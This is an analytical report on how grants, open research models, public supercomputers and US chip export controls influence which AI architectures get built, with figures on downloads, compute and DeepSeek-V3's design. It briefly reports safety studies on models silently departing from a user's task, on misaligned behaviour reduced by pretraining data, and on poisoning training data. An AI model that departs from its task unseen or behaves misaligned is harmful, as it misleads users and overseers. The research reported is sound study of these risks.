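The experts were most enthusiastic about interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance. All 17 took the danger of AI seriously, but none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group with more pessimistic views. AI researchers in general may have been more sceptical of the paradigm. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. Models have improved greatly since then, so both groups might answer differently today.

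### Did the grants cause the growth?

Funders choose topics that look promising, and promising topics tend to grow even without grants, so it is hard to tell how much of a topic's growth the grants caused. Suppose 20 people work on each of two topics. A funder supports the more promising one, which grows to 60 people, while the other grows to 25. Comparing the two suggests that the funder added 35 people. But if better tools and new jobs at companies would have brought the first topic to 50 people without any grants, the funder added only 10.

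Career records have the same problem. Interpretability grew while researchers moved into it, but they may have moved because open-weight models had made the work easier and companies had begun to hire. In that case, both the grants and the career moves were partly results of the topic's success.

A better test compares projects that narrowly won a grant with similar projects that narrowly missed one. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over five years, perhaps because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could attempt a similar comparison, since its evaluators rank the projects that apply. No AI safety funder appears to have published one.

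Rejected applicants can now apply to more funders than they once could. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017. Grants from that period are therefore more likely to have changed what people worked on than grants in 2026, when several funders may want to support the same group. For instance, the research organisation FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters including three of the four funders in the first table, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

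Selection can also hold back unusual ideas. EA Funds wrote in its closing announcement that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to believe in overlooked or "low status" ideas. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 areas favoured subjects its evaluators already knew. A topic that gets little money for this reason will make little progress, and the next evaluator may take that as proof that it was never promising.

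OpenAI's weight-sparse models are independent evidence that Open Philanthropy's caution about transparent architectures was reasonable. OpenAI did not need a grant to train them, and they were still far too expensive to compete with ordinary models. The case for caution is weaker for designs whose performance penalty nobody has measured, such as Scientist AI, and for designs close to what laboratories already use, such as models that put more of their reasoning into words. A donor with $100 million could learn more about these designs from one large test than from many small grants.

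## Usage data: which open models and tools researchers build on

Anyone who releases a free, well-documented AI model can influence what other people study. Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI built for researchers, made it much easier to study how language models change during training. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope gives interpretability researchers a strong reason to work on Gemma models. But Pythia and Gemma are ordinary transformers. Alibaba and Nvidia released the open models that brought many users to a partly different architecture, and they did so because they wanted more efficient models rather than safer ones.

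### Why researchers gather around one model

A researcher who picks an unfamiliar model has to get it running, write software that records its internal numbers, and check that known results still hold. Suppose this takes eight weeks and the study itself takes two. If the researcher publishes the software, the next study of the same model takes two weeks instead of ten, and its results are easy to compare with those of the first. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each adopter likewise makes a technology more valuable to the next.

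BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, shows how heavily researchers can rely on one open model. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers know about grammar. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. The reviewers attribute this partly to BERT's early availability, though it also performed well and suited many kinds of question. BERT's lead faded in later years, when most studies turned to models that generate text.

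### Models and tools made for research

In April 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers trained each size twice, once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on the Pile without near-duplicates (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). For each of the 16 models they published 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during training. Ten of these come from the first 512 training steps, and the others are 1,000 steps apart. Every size was trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can find out exactly which text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint.

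Pythia's training checkpoints allow experiments that are impossible with a finished model alone. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on the test they targeted. They also found that larger Pythia models became more accurate on tasks involving common terms than rare ones, but only after about 45% of training. Earlier studies of training had mostly used models or checkpoints that outsiders couldn't get. GPT-2 came with one checkpoint per model and the open-weight model BLOOM with eight. Without Pythia, some of this research would probably have waited until someone else released a similar set.

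Pythia's designers closely followed common practice, even where they expected this to make the smaller models worse. But they made one small choice to aid interpretability, using separate sets of weights for input and output tokens.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, builds a fully open family of models called OLMo. Ai2 (2026) publishes the models with their training data, checkpoints and tests of design choices. Its stated aim is open science rather than safety, but OLMo is useful for checking results from more popular models. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) found that OLMo learned its training problems much as Llama and Qwen did, but got no better at new ones. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) did improve OLMo with a different training method. Its researchers valued OLMo's public training data because it helps address the worry that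 a model has already seen the test questions.

TransformerLens, a 2022 software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, lets researchers record and change the internal activations of many models with the same commands. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used it to repeat an earlier experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia and then try it on Llama. Tools like this make it easy to switch between transformers. TransformerLens is much less useful for studying networks without attention layers, although more general tools exist.

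Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders, additional networks that help researchers read a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of patterns, many of which match recognisable concepts, and it tries to rebuild the activity from only a few of them. In its simplest form, training minimises:

error in rebuilding the activity + λ × number of patterns used

The first Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the earlier release enabled safety research on hallucination and on secret information stored in a model.

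Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. To make it, Google DeepMind trained more than 1 trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as the five models have together. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that tools covering several layers at once need especially large amounts of computation, which grows with the square of the number of layers unless special software is used. Few universities could build a comparable set of tools for another model. Outside groups have also adapted their software to the release. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page gives instructions for loading the tools with SAELens, an outside library, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers interactive demonstrations. A safety-motivated team has therefore made the Gemma 3 models much easier to study than their rivals.

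### Counting downloads, derivatives and papers

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counts each request for a model's files as a download. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used these counts to track about 1,500 language models. They also counted derivatives, which are models that people have adapted from another model and uploaded. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackaged a model for local use.

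*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured use in research more directly. It used software to search 21 million scientific papers for those whose researchers had trained, tested or otherwise used language models, not just mentioned them, and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026. It separated papers that use a single family of models, where the choice reflects the researchers' preference, from papers that use several, often to compare them.

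| Measure | Qwen (Alibaba) | Llama (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 942 million | 476 million |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% |
| Share of papers using one family, first half of 2026 | 22% | 8.6% |
| Share of papers using several families, first half of 2026 | 62% | 41% |

OpenAI's GPT models, which are mostly closed, still appeared in more papers than either of the other two. They were used in 44% of papers that used one model family and 65% of papers that used several.

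Researchers use models made for research far less than commercial ones. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026. Dunivin gives no separate figures for OLMo or Pythia, but all open-weight families apart from seven large commercial ones together accounted for only 7% of papers that used a single family. That figure covers every scientific field, and most scientists want a tool for sorting text or answering questions. Pythia's share is probably much higher among people who study how models work.

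Newer figures show an even larger lead for Qwen. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama. Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). That averages more than 500 million a month, while Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for February. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Alibaba may also have counted more kinds of model.

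Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. Automated software tests repeatedly download small models, and Lambert and Brand suspect that this inflates the counts of unusual architectures most, because testers use one small model to represent the whole type. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, nearly as many as Ai2's whole range had gained by March, and most of these probably did not come from researchers starting a study. A looped or interpretable model could likewise collect a million downloads with hardly any users. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers adds only one to the count.

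### Early leaders lost their users

Early open models have not kept their lead. Models from the French company Mistral were the basis of 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share reached 44% in August 2024, and Qwen's was 69% by February 2026. Meta's share of the text generated through OpenRouter, a service that runs open models for customers, fell from 37% to zero in seven months of 2025. Lambert and Brand observe that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users pick the best model available. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average.

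Openness by itself doesn't seem to attract many scientists. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 researchers at Chinese institutions chose a Chinese open-weight family for 37% of papers that used a single model family, compared with 9% for papers with no visible link to China. They chose other open-weight families slightly less often than everyone else did, though they should have favoured those too if they valued openness for its own sake. Dunivin concludes that publishing a model's weights leads to scientific use only when the model is also competitive in performance and price.

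This counts against the prediction that early releases keep their users, at least for ordinary users of standard transformers. Switching from Llama to Qwen is easy because the same software runs both. Moving to a design that existing tools can't handle would take much more work, so increasing returns may still keep users on transformers even though they no longer keep them on any one company's models.

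### Did any release change the architecture?

Interpretability researchers have mostly moved from one transformer to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists applying interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem. It devotes about three of its more than 100 pages to models designed to be interpretable from the start.

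Adapting an open model usually preserves its architecture. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that when developers withhold data and code, their design decisions become defaults for everyone who builds on their models. Most of the 151,000 Qwen derivatives therefore have the architecture Alibaba chose. Exceptions include Titus's add-on, which makes an already trained Qwen model loop its layers.

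Alibaba has also changed that architecture. In Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, three out of four layers replace ordinary attention with a mechanism that resembles Mamba's and needs less computation. The model had 15.3 million downloads by May 2026, the second-highest total in its size class. Alibaba used a similar mixture in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Sixty days after release, one Qwen3.5 model had almost nine times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which combines Mamba layers with attention, had 11 times as many by the same measure.

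A new architecture can therefore spread quickly if it comes in a capable model from a popular family. Most of these users probably wanted a good, cheap model and didn't care how its layers worked. Neither company made the change for safety reasons, and the new layers don't make the models' reasoning easier to read.

No interpretable design has had success similar to Qwen3.5's. Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded models in each size class, and none of the 70 is interpretable by design. This is only weak evidence against Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which had been out for three months and would have needed more than 30 million downloads to make the list for its size. But a design that requires users to give up performance is unlikely to spread as Qwen3.5 did.

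A well-documented open transformer can make alternatives cheaper to test, though it doesn't persuade anyone to leave the paradigm. Gu and Dao trained Mamba on the Pile, the text EleutherAI had used for Pythia, and for the same number of tokens, so they could compare it with the finished Pythia models without training their own transformers for this comparison. Open Philanthropy used the smallest Pythia model as the standard that a more transparent architecture had to meet.

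### How long OpenAI held back GPT-2

Some safety-motivated developers have withheld their models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

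By then others had reproduced GPT-2. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded Conjecture, had trained another version by June but decided not to release it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months, but it did not slow the spread of the design, because OpenAI had described the architecture from the beginning.

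The partial release of GPT-2 also had a lasting effect on research. The smallest version was free, easy to run and available first, and interpretability researchers were still experimenting on it in 2025. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. In response, Leahy and others founded EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open equivalent, and the group later produced Pythia.

### Laboratories now publish less

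OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish, with a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index's criteria also changed.

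It is hard to credit safety for much of this, because companies that fear competitors and companies that fear misuse will withhold the same details, and OpenAI gave both reasons at once. Withholding probably stays effective for longer than it did in 2019, since few outsiders can afford to reproduce a leading model. But it also hinders safety research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) examines how missing information about closed models limits what researchers can conclude from evaluating them, comparing them or studying their mechanisms. Researchers can't interpret a network whose weights and activations they can't see, so secrecy pushes them towards open models that may differ from the ones they worry about.

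Someone trying to change the paradigm can at best delay a dangerous design by withholding it. They need to share a safer design, because other developers can't adopt something they know nothing about.

### From popular models to leading ones

Download counts overstate a model's influence on the companies that matter most for the choice of paradigm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their leading models from scratch and seldom build on anyone else's. A download by a leading laboratory counts the same as a student's, even if the laboratory only wants to compare the model with its own. The models people download are also small. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the download history of 851,000 models, and Hugging Face's summary of the paper gives the median size in 2025 as 406 million parameters. Leading laboratories have little reason to copy the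 architecture of a model that size just because it is popular.

Open releases are more likely to influence these companies through methods and people. A technique developed on Pythia can later be used on a closed model, and someone who learned interpretability on GPT-2 may later join a leading laboratory. So far this has mainly given the laboratories better ways to examine transformers.

Developers of leading models can also adopt designs from open research. Geiping and colleagues published their looped model 19 months before the report that OpenAI was using a similar technique in Astra. OpenAI may have developed the technique independently, since looping layers was an old idea. If it did learn from the open release, that release contributed to a move away from readable reasoning.

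## Computing power for researchers: allocation records, surveys and pledges

Researchers outside the leading laboratories rarely have enough computing power to train a rival design large enough to be convincing. Governments now give some of them time on supercomputers. This has supported useful safety research, but most of the published examples concern ordinary language models. OpenAI once promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but people who knew the team's work say it never received that share.

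The size of a test matters because a design's performance penalty can change as models grow, as it did with softmax linear units. A laboratory therefore has a sensible reason to ignore a design that has worked only in a small test, and the design's supporters can't answer that objection without a larger test.

A shortage of computing power also delays the correction of errors. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective. Three years later, controlled experiments showed that the objective had contributed less than they thought, but by then many people had built on the original explanation.

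### What academics have

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about their access to GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting computing power from cloud companies. More than half used GPUs to analyse models, while 17% trained models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

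The sample was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with complaints. But an earlier survey of language researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), also found that 57% had been unable to run experiments because they lacked computing power, while 36% reported no shortage.

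Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long academics would need to repeat well-known training runs. EleutherAI used 64 GPUs for three days to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. With better software settings, four A100 GPUs could train it in 18 days, using less than half as many GPU-days. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters would take 133 days on the same four chips, compared with 71 for a Pythia model of that size. Few respondents could keep four GPUs for even a month, so most could not have repeated the main experiment behind Mamba, one of the best-known alternatives to the transformer.

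*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined universities' output by selecting, from 650 notable models, those in the top quarter of their time for computing power. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 by themselves and universities built one.

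The same study examined about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning. Areas whose papers mentioned computing more had a smaller share of papers from purely academic teams, and the pattern was especially strong in language modelling. This doesn't prove that the cost of computing drove academics away, since many prefer varied questions that need little of it. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public computing schemes to favour work that companies neglect, including interpretability, safety and risky research that might lead to new paradigms.

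Since those surveys, the most computing power a British academic can request has grown to about 2,000 times what four GPUs provide in a week. The largest commercial training runs have also grown.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Working for a rich laboratory does not guarantee access to its chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between budgets.

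The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five sources thought access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had trouble from the start, in which case the boardroom fight was less of a cause.

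The pledge was also vague enough that OpenAI could deny breaking it. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have been on schedule when it dissolved the team in May 2024. The company later told US senators that its commitment was to "AI safety over a multi-year period", so work by other teams could count.

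Even on a generous reading, OpenAI promised only a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the company acquires more. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of it three years later. A stronger pledge would commit a share of current computing power, define which work counts and let an outside auditor check the figures.

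Keeping the promise would probably have produced more research on the existing paradigm. In December 2023 the team published experiments on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, a problem that arises with ordinary language models. Kahn's source said the shortage of computing power held back more ambitious ideas, but there is no public sign that those ideas involved a new architecture.

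### Public supercomputers in late 2026

Britain's AI Research Resource is the scheme with the most explicit safety purpose. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each containing an H100 GPU. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* list research that informs "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among the machine's purposes. The UK government also promised its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, priority access. Slides from Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC, 2024) show that the institute has its own allocation but do not give its size.

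The open competitions have since concentrated on science and economic growth. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU hours for subjects such as fusion, materials, medicine and AI for scientific discovery. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. Safety was not a priority area, but the call covered new algorithms, so a team with a new architecture could have applied if it presented the work as a contribution to science. Applicants review one another's proposals, and one criterion is whether the project offers an opportunity that would not exist without the machine.

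Unusual ideas fit more easily into smaller awards. UKRI, the national research funder, offers up to 10,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI or Zenith, the Cambridge machine that replaced Dawn, for uses that include testing new algorithms. Start-ups in the government's Sovereign AI fund can receive far more, up to 1 million hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

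The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lends researchers computing power, data and models that government agencies and companies contribute. Its pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024, with more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). California Compute, an advocacy group, puts the federal capacity at roughly 5,000 H100 GPUs, a little less than Isambard-AI's. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR (Bruch (2026)). The centre will coordinate access but will not buy supercomputers, and Congress has not yet given NAIRR a permanent legal basis.

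The NSF's total does not show how many of the 800 projects concerned safety. At least one alignment study, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), used the scheme. It examines how alignment training can make language models silently depart from the user's task, again a question about existing models.

Europe has more hardware. California Compute lists 15 "AI Factories" by 2026, with free access for researchers and a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 that also covers Europe's other public supercomputing. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. The network is mainly meant to help European companies and researchers use AI, and its headline figures do not separate out safety research.

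California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, called for a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, which still has no computers. The legislature left the project out of the budget in 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) describes how an independent group then organised the planning consortium with the state's approval. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the California Government Operations Agency recommended that CalCompute let independent researchers test advanced models, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay for outside verification. That would help people check leading models, but not necessarily train a different kind of model.

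### One supercomputer and one frontier training run

The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers normally use for training. In practice a large run achieves perhaps 40% of that. For the whole of Isambard-AI:

5,448 GPUs × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.18 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

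10²⁶ ÷ (2.18 × 10¹⁸) = 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 530 days

Britain's most powerful public computer would therefore need almost a year and a half for one such run, even with no other users. JUPITER would need about four months. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets a goal of increasing capacity at least 20-fold by 2030. Computers with 20 times Isambard's capacity could finish the run in under a month, though the largest runs may have grown by then.

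The same assumptions show what individual researchers can do. The first row uses the A100's lower speed.

| Allocation | GPU hours | Approximate FLOP | Fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a week | 672 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1/330,000 |
| Largest small UK award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 1/7,000 |
| Largest award in the 2026 UK call | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1/50 |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | about 2/3 |

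These awards are more useful for testing alternatives than the comparison with a frontier run suggests. Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements imply that repeating the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba run would take about 7,100 H100 GPU-hours, which fits within the small award. The largest award provides more than six times the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If a safer design had only a modest performance penalty, a team could use that award to compare it with an ordinary transformer at a size that a laboratory would take seriously.

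The largest award would not be enough to make a very inefficient design competitive. OpenAI's weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. If that ratio held at larger sizes, the award would produce a sparse model about as capable as a Pythia model with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The result could still show whether the ratio shrinks as models grow.

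### What researchers did with the machines

The best evidence that a public allocation influenced a leading laboratory comes from Geodesic Research, a non-profit safety group in Cambridge. Its researchers used Isambard-AI to train language models from scratch while varying how the training text portrayed AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding positive portrayals reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, with little loss of capability. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that OpenAI has since used Geodesic's artificial training texts in its own experiments.

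This could change how developers train models, but it doesn't affect the models' architecture or how they reason. Geodesic's researchers also don't know whether the effect would survive further training or prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour.

They write that access to Isambard and help from a private computing supplier made the work possible. A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), likewise says that the AI Security Institute's allocation made its work possible. Researchers have good reason to be generous when they thank a supporter, and Coefficient Giving, which funds Geodesic, could probably have paid for commercial computing. Still, few groups were doing this kind of experiment, so the free access probably made the work happen sooner.

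Free software also helped. *Alignment Pretraining* credits EleutherAI, Ai2 and others with making pretraining research much easier, because the team did not have to write its own training system. A team with an unfamiliar architecture would have to write or adapt more of the software, so the same number of free GPU hours is more useful to a team training an ordinary transformer.

Other users of Isambard-AI have built language models for Welsh and Scottish Gaelic, looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in health data, and trained *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) on historical text. The AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study how easily an attacker can corrupt a model by poisoning its training data. These projects may be valuable, but none is a search for a safer paradigm.

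Geiping and colleagues tested a different way for models to reason by training a looped model on Frontier, a public supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their computing time came from INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme. Few universities could have paid for that run, and the model became a leading public example of recurrent depth. A programme that rewards novelty without considering safety can therefore help a design that is harder to monitor.

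Public computing has so far mostly supported more work on existing architectures. Limited capacity only partly explains this, since even the small British award could support a modest test of an alternative. The competitions also favour science and growth, and researchers who want quick results have good reasons to use familiar designs.

Better records could overturn this judgement. For each award, a scheme would need to publish the GPU hours, the architecture, whether the team trained the model from scratch and whether safety was a reason for the project. Project titles are not enough, because "efficient language modelling" could describe a new architecture or a small change to a transformer. Someone would then have to check whether other developers adopted the results.

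UKRI could also use the British call to estimate what would have happened without the awards. The organisers use partial randomisation to choose among applications of similar quality, so UKRI could spend two years following the applicants who won or lost by chance and compare what they built. If the losers trained the same models on other computers, the public machine made little difference to the choice of design. UKRI would probably have to combine several calls, because 8 million hours are enough for at most 160 awards of the smallest size or five of the largest.

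## A natural experiment: chip export controls and the architectures of Chinese laboratories

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, while American companies have bought whatever they could afford. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much limits on hardware change the designs that developers choose. It doesn't show how well a safety policy works, because the US government wanted to protect national security and keep a technological lead, and none of the rules required anyone to build a safer kind of system. Some people who worry about AI did support the controls, including Amodei, who hoped to gain time for interpretability.

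The export controls changed how DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its designs, split training across its chips. They probably also led it to adopt methods that save memory and computation earlier than it otherwise would have. However, Western developers adopted many of the same methods without facing such controls. The resulting designs make little difference to alignment.

### What Chinese companies could buy

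The rule of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing speed and one on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links of its best chip, the H100, and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), revised the controls. This office of the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed and set a main limit of 4,800 on a measure of computing speed:

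total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100 and H800 both perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives each a score of about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400 but had more and faster memory than the H100. The first rule had made fast links between chips scarce in China, and the second made processing power scarce.

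| Date | What the US did | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips with both fast computing and fast links | They bought the H800, which has slower links |
| October 2023 | Restricted chips by computing speed alone | They lost the H800 and later got the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted separate sales of high-speed memory | Chinese chipmakers had more trouble getting memory |
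| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Sales stopped until the US relented that summer |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200 case by case | They could seek chips more than six times as fast as the H20 |
| November 2026 | Restricted foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting restricted chips abroad became harder |

Before January 2026, officials' default was to refuse a licence for a chip like the H200, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Exporters now have to show, among other things, that there is enough supply for American customers, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

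Chinese companies could also use chips abroad. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But the company could rent the same chips from somebody else's data centre, a gap that *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already pointed out. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

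Many restricted chips reached China despite the export controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these chips amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the controls began. Some of the Chinese laboratories in this experiment were therefore much shorter of chips than others.

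### How DeepSeek saved memory

A transformer stores some numbers for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. Its attention mechanism has many "heads", which track different relationships between tokens. For each token, every head stores a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes on. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the formula for ordinary attention:

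numbers stored per token and layer = 2 × heads × numbers per head

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 128 attention heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Ordinary attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores 512 numbers from which the model can rebuild the keys and values of all 128 heads, plus 64 that carry information about the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than ordinary attention would store.

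The model stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, and each number takes two bytes, so a token needs 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the same figure and compares it with those of other models.

| Model | Memory per token | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, if it used ordinary attention | 4,000 KB | 400 GB |
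| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. With ordinary attention, a single conversation of 100,000 tokens would fill the memory of five H800s, not counting the model's weights.

The factor of 57 exaggerates DeepSeek's lead, because its rivals had already stopped using ordinary attention. In Llama and Qwen, groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token, only 3.6 times as many as a DeepSeek layer. The rest of the difference in the table is because Llama and Qwen have more layers.

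### How DeepSeek saved arithmetic and worked around slow links

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Most layers send each token to eight of 256 experts, plus one expert that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

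DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but 8-bit numbers cover a small range, so one unusually large value can reduce the precision of the others. To limit this, the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups. They also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits when adding results, so they moved the running totals to more precise storage after every 128 multiplications. In trial runs, the model's error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

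The slow links were a harder problem. The experts in each layer were spread over 64 chips in eight machines, and every token's numbers had to travel to the chips that held its experts. Sending data took about as long as computing. DeepSeek dealt with this in two ways:

1. A schedule called DualPipe lets chips compute on one batch of data while they send another. If computing and sending each take 10 milliseconds, doing one after the other takes 20, while doing both at once takes little more than 10.
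2. Each token may use experts on at most four machines. Its numbers cross the slow network once for each machine, then spread over the faster links inside it. This halves the traffic of a token whose experts would otherwise be on all eight machines.

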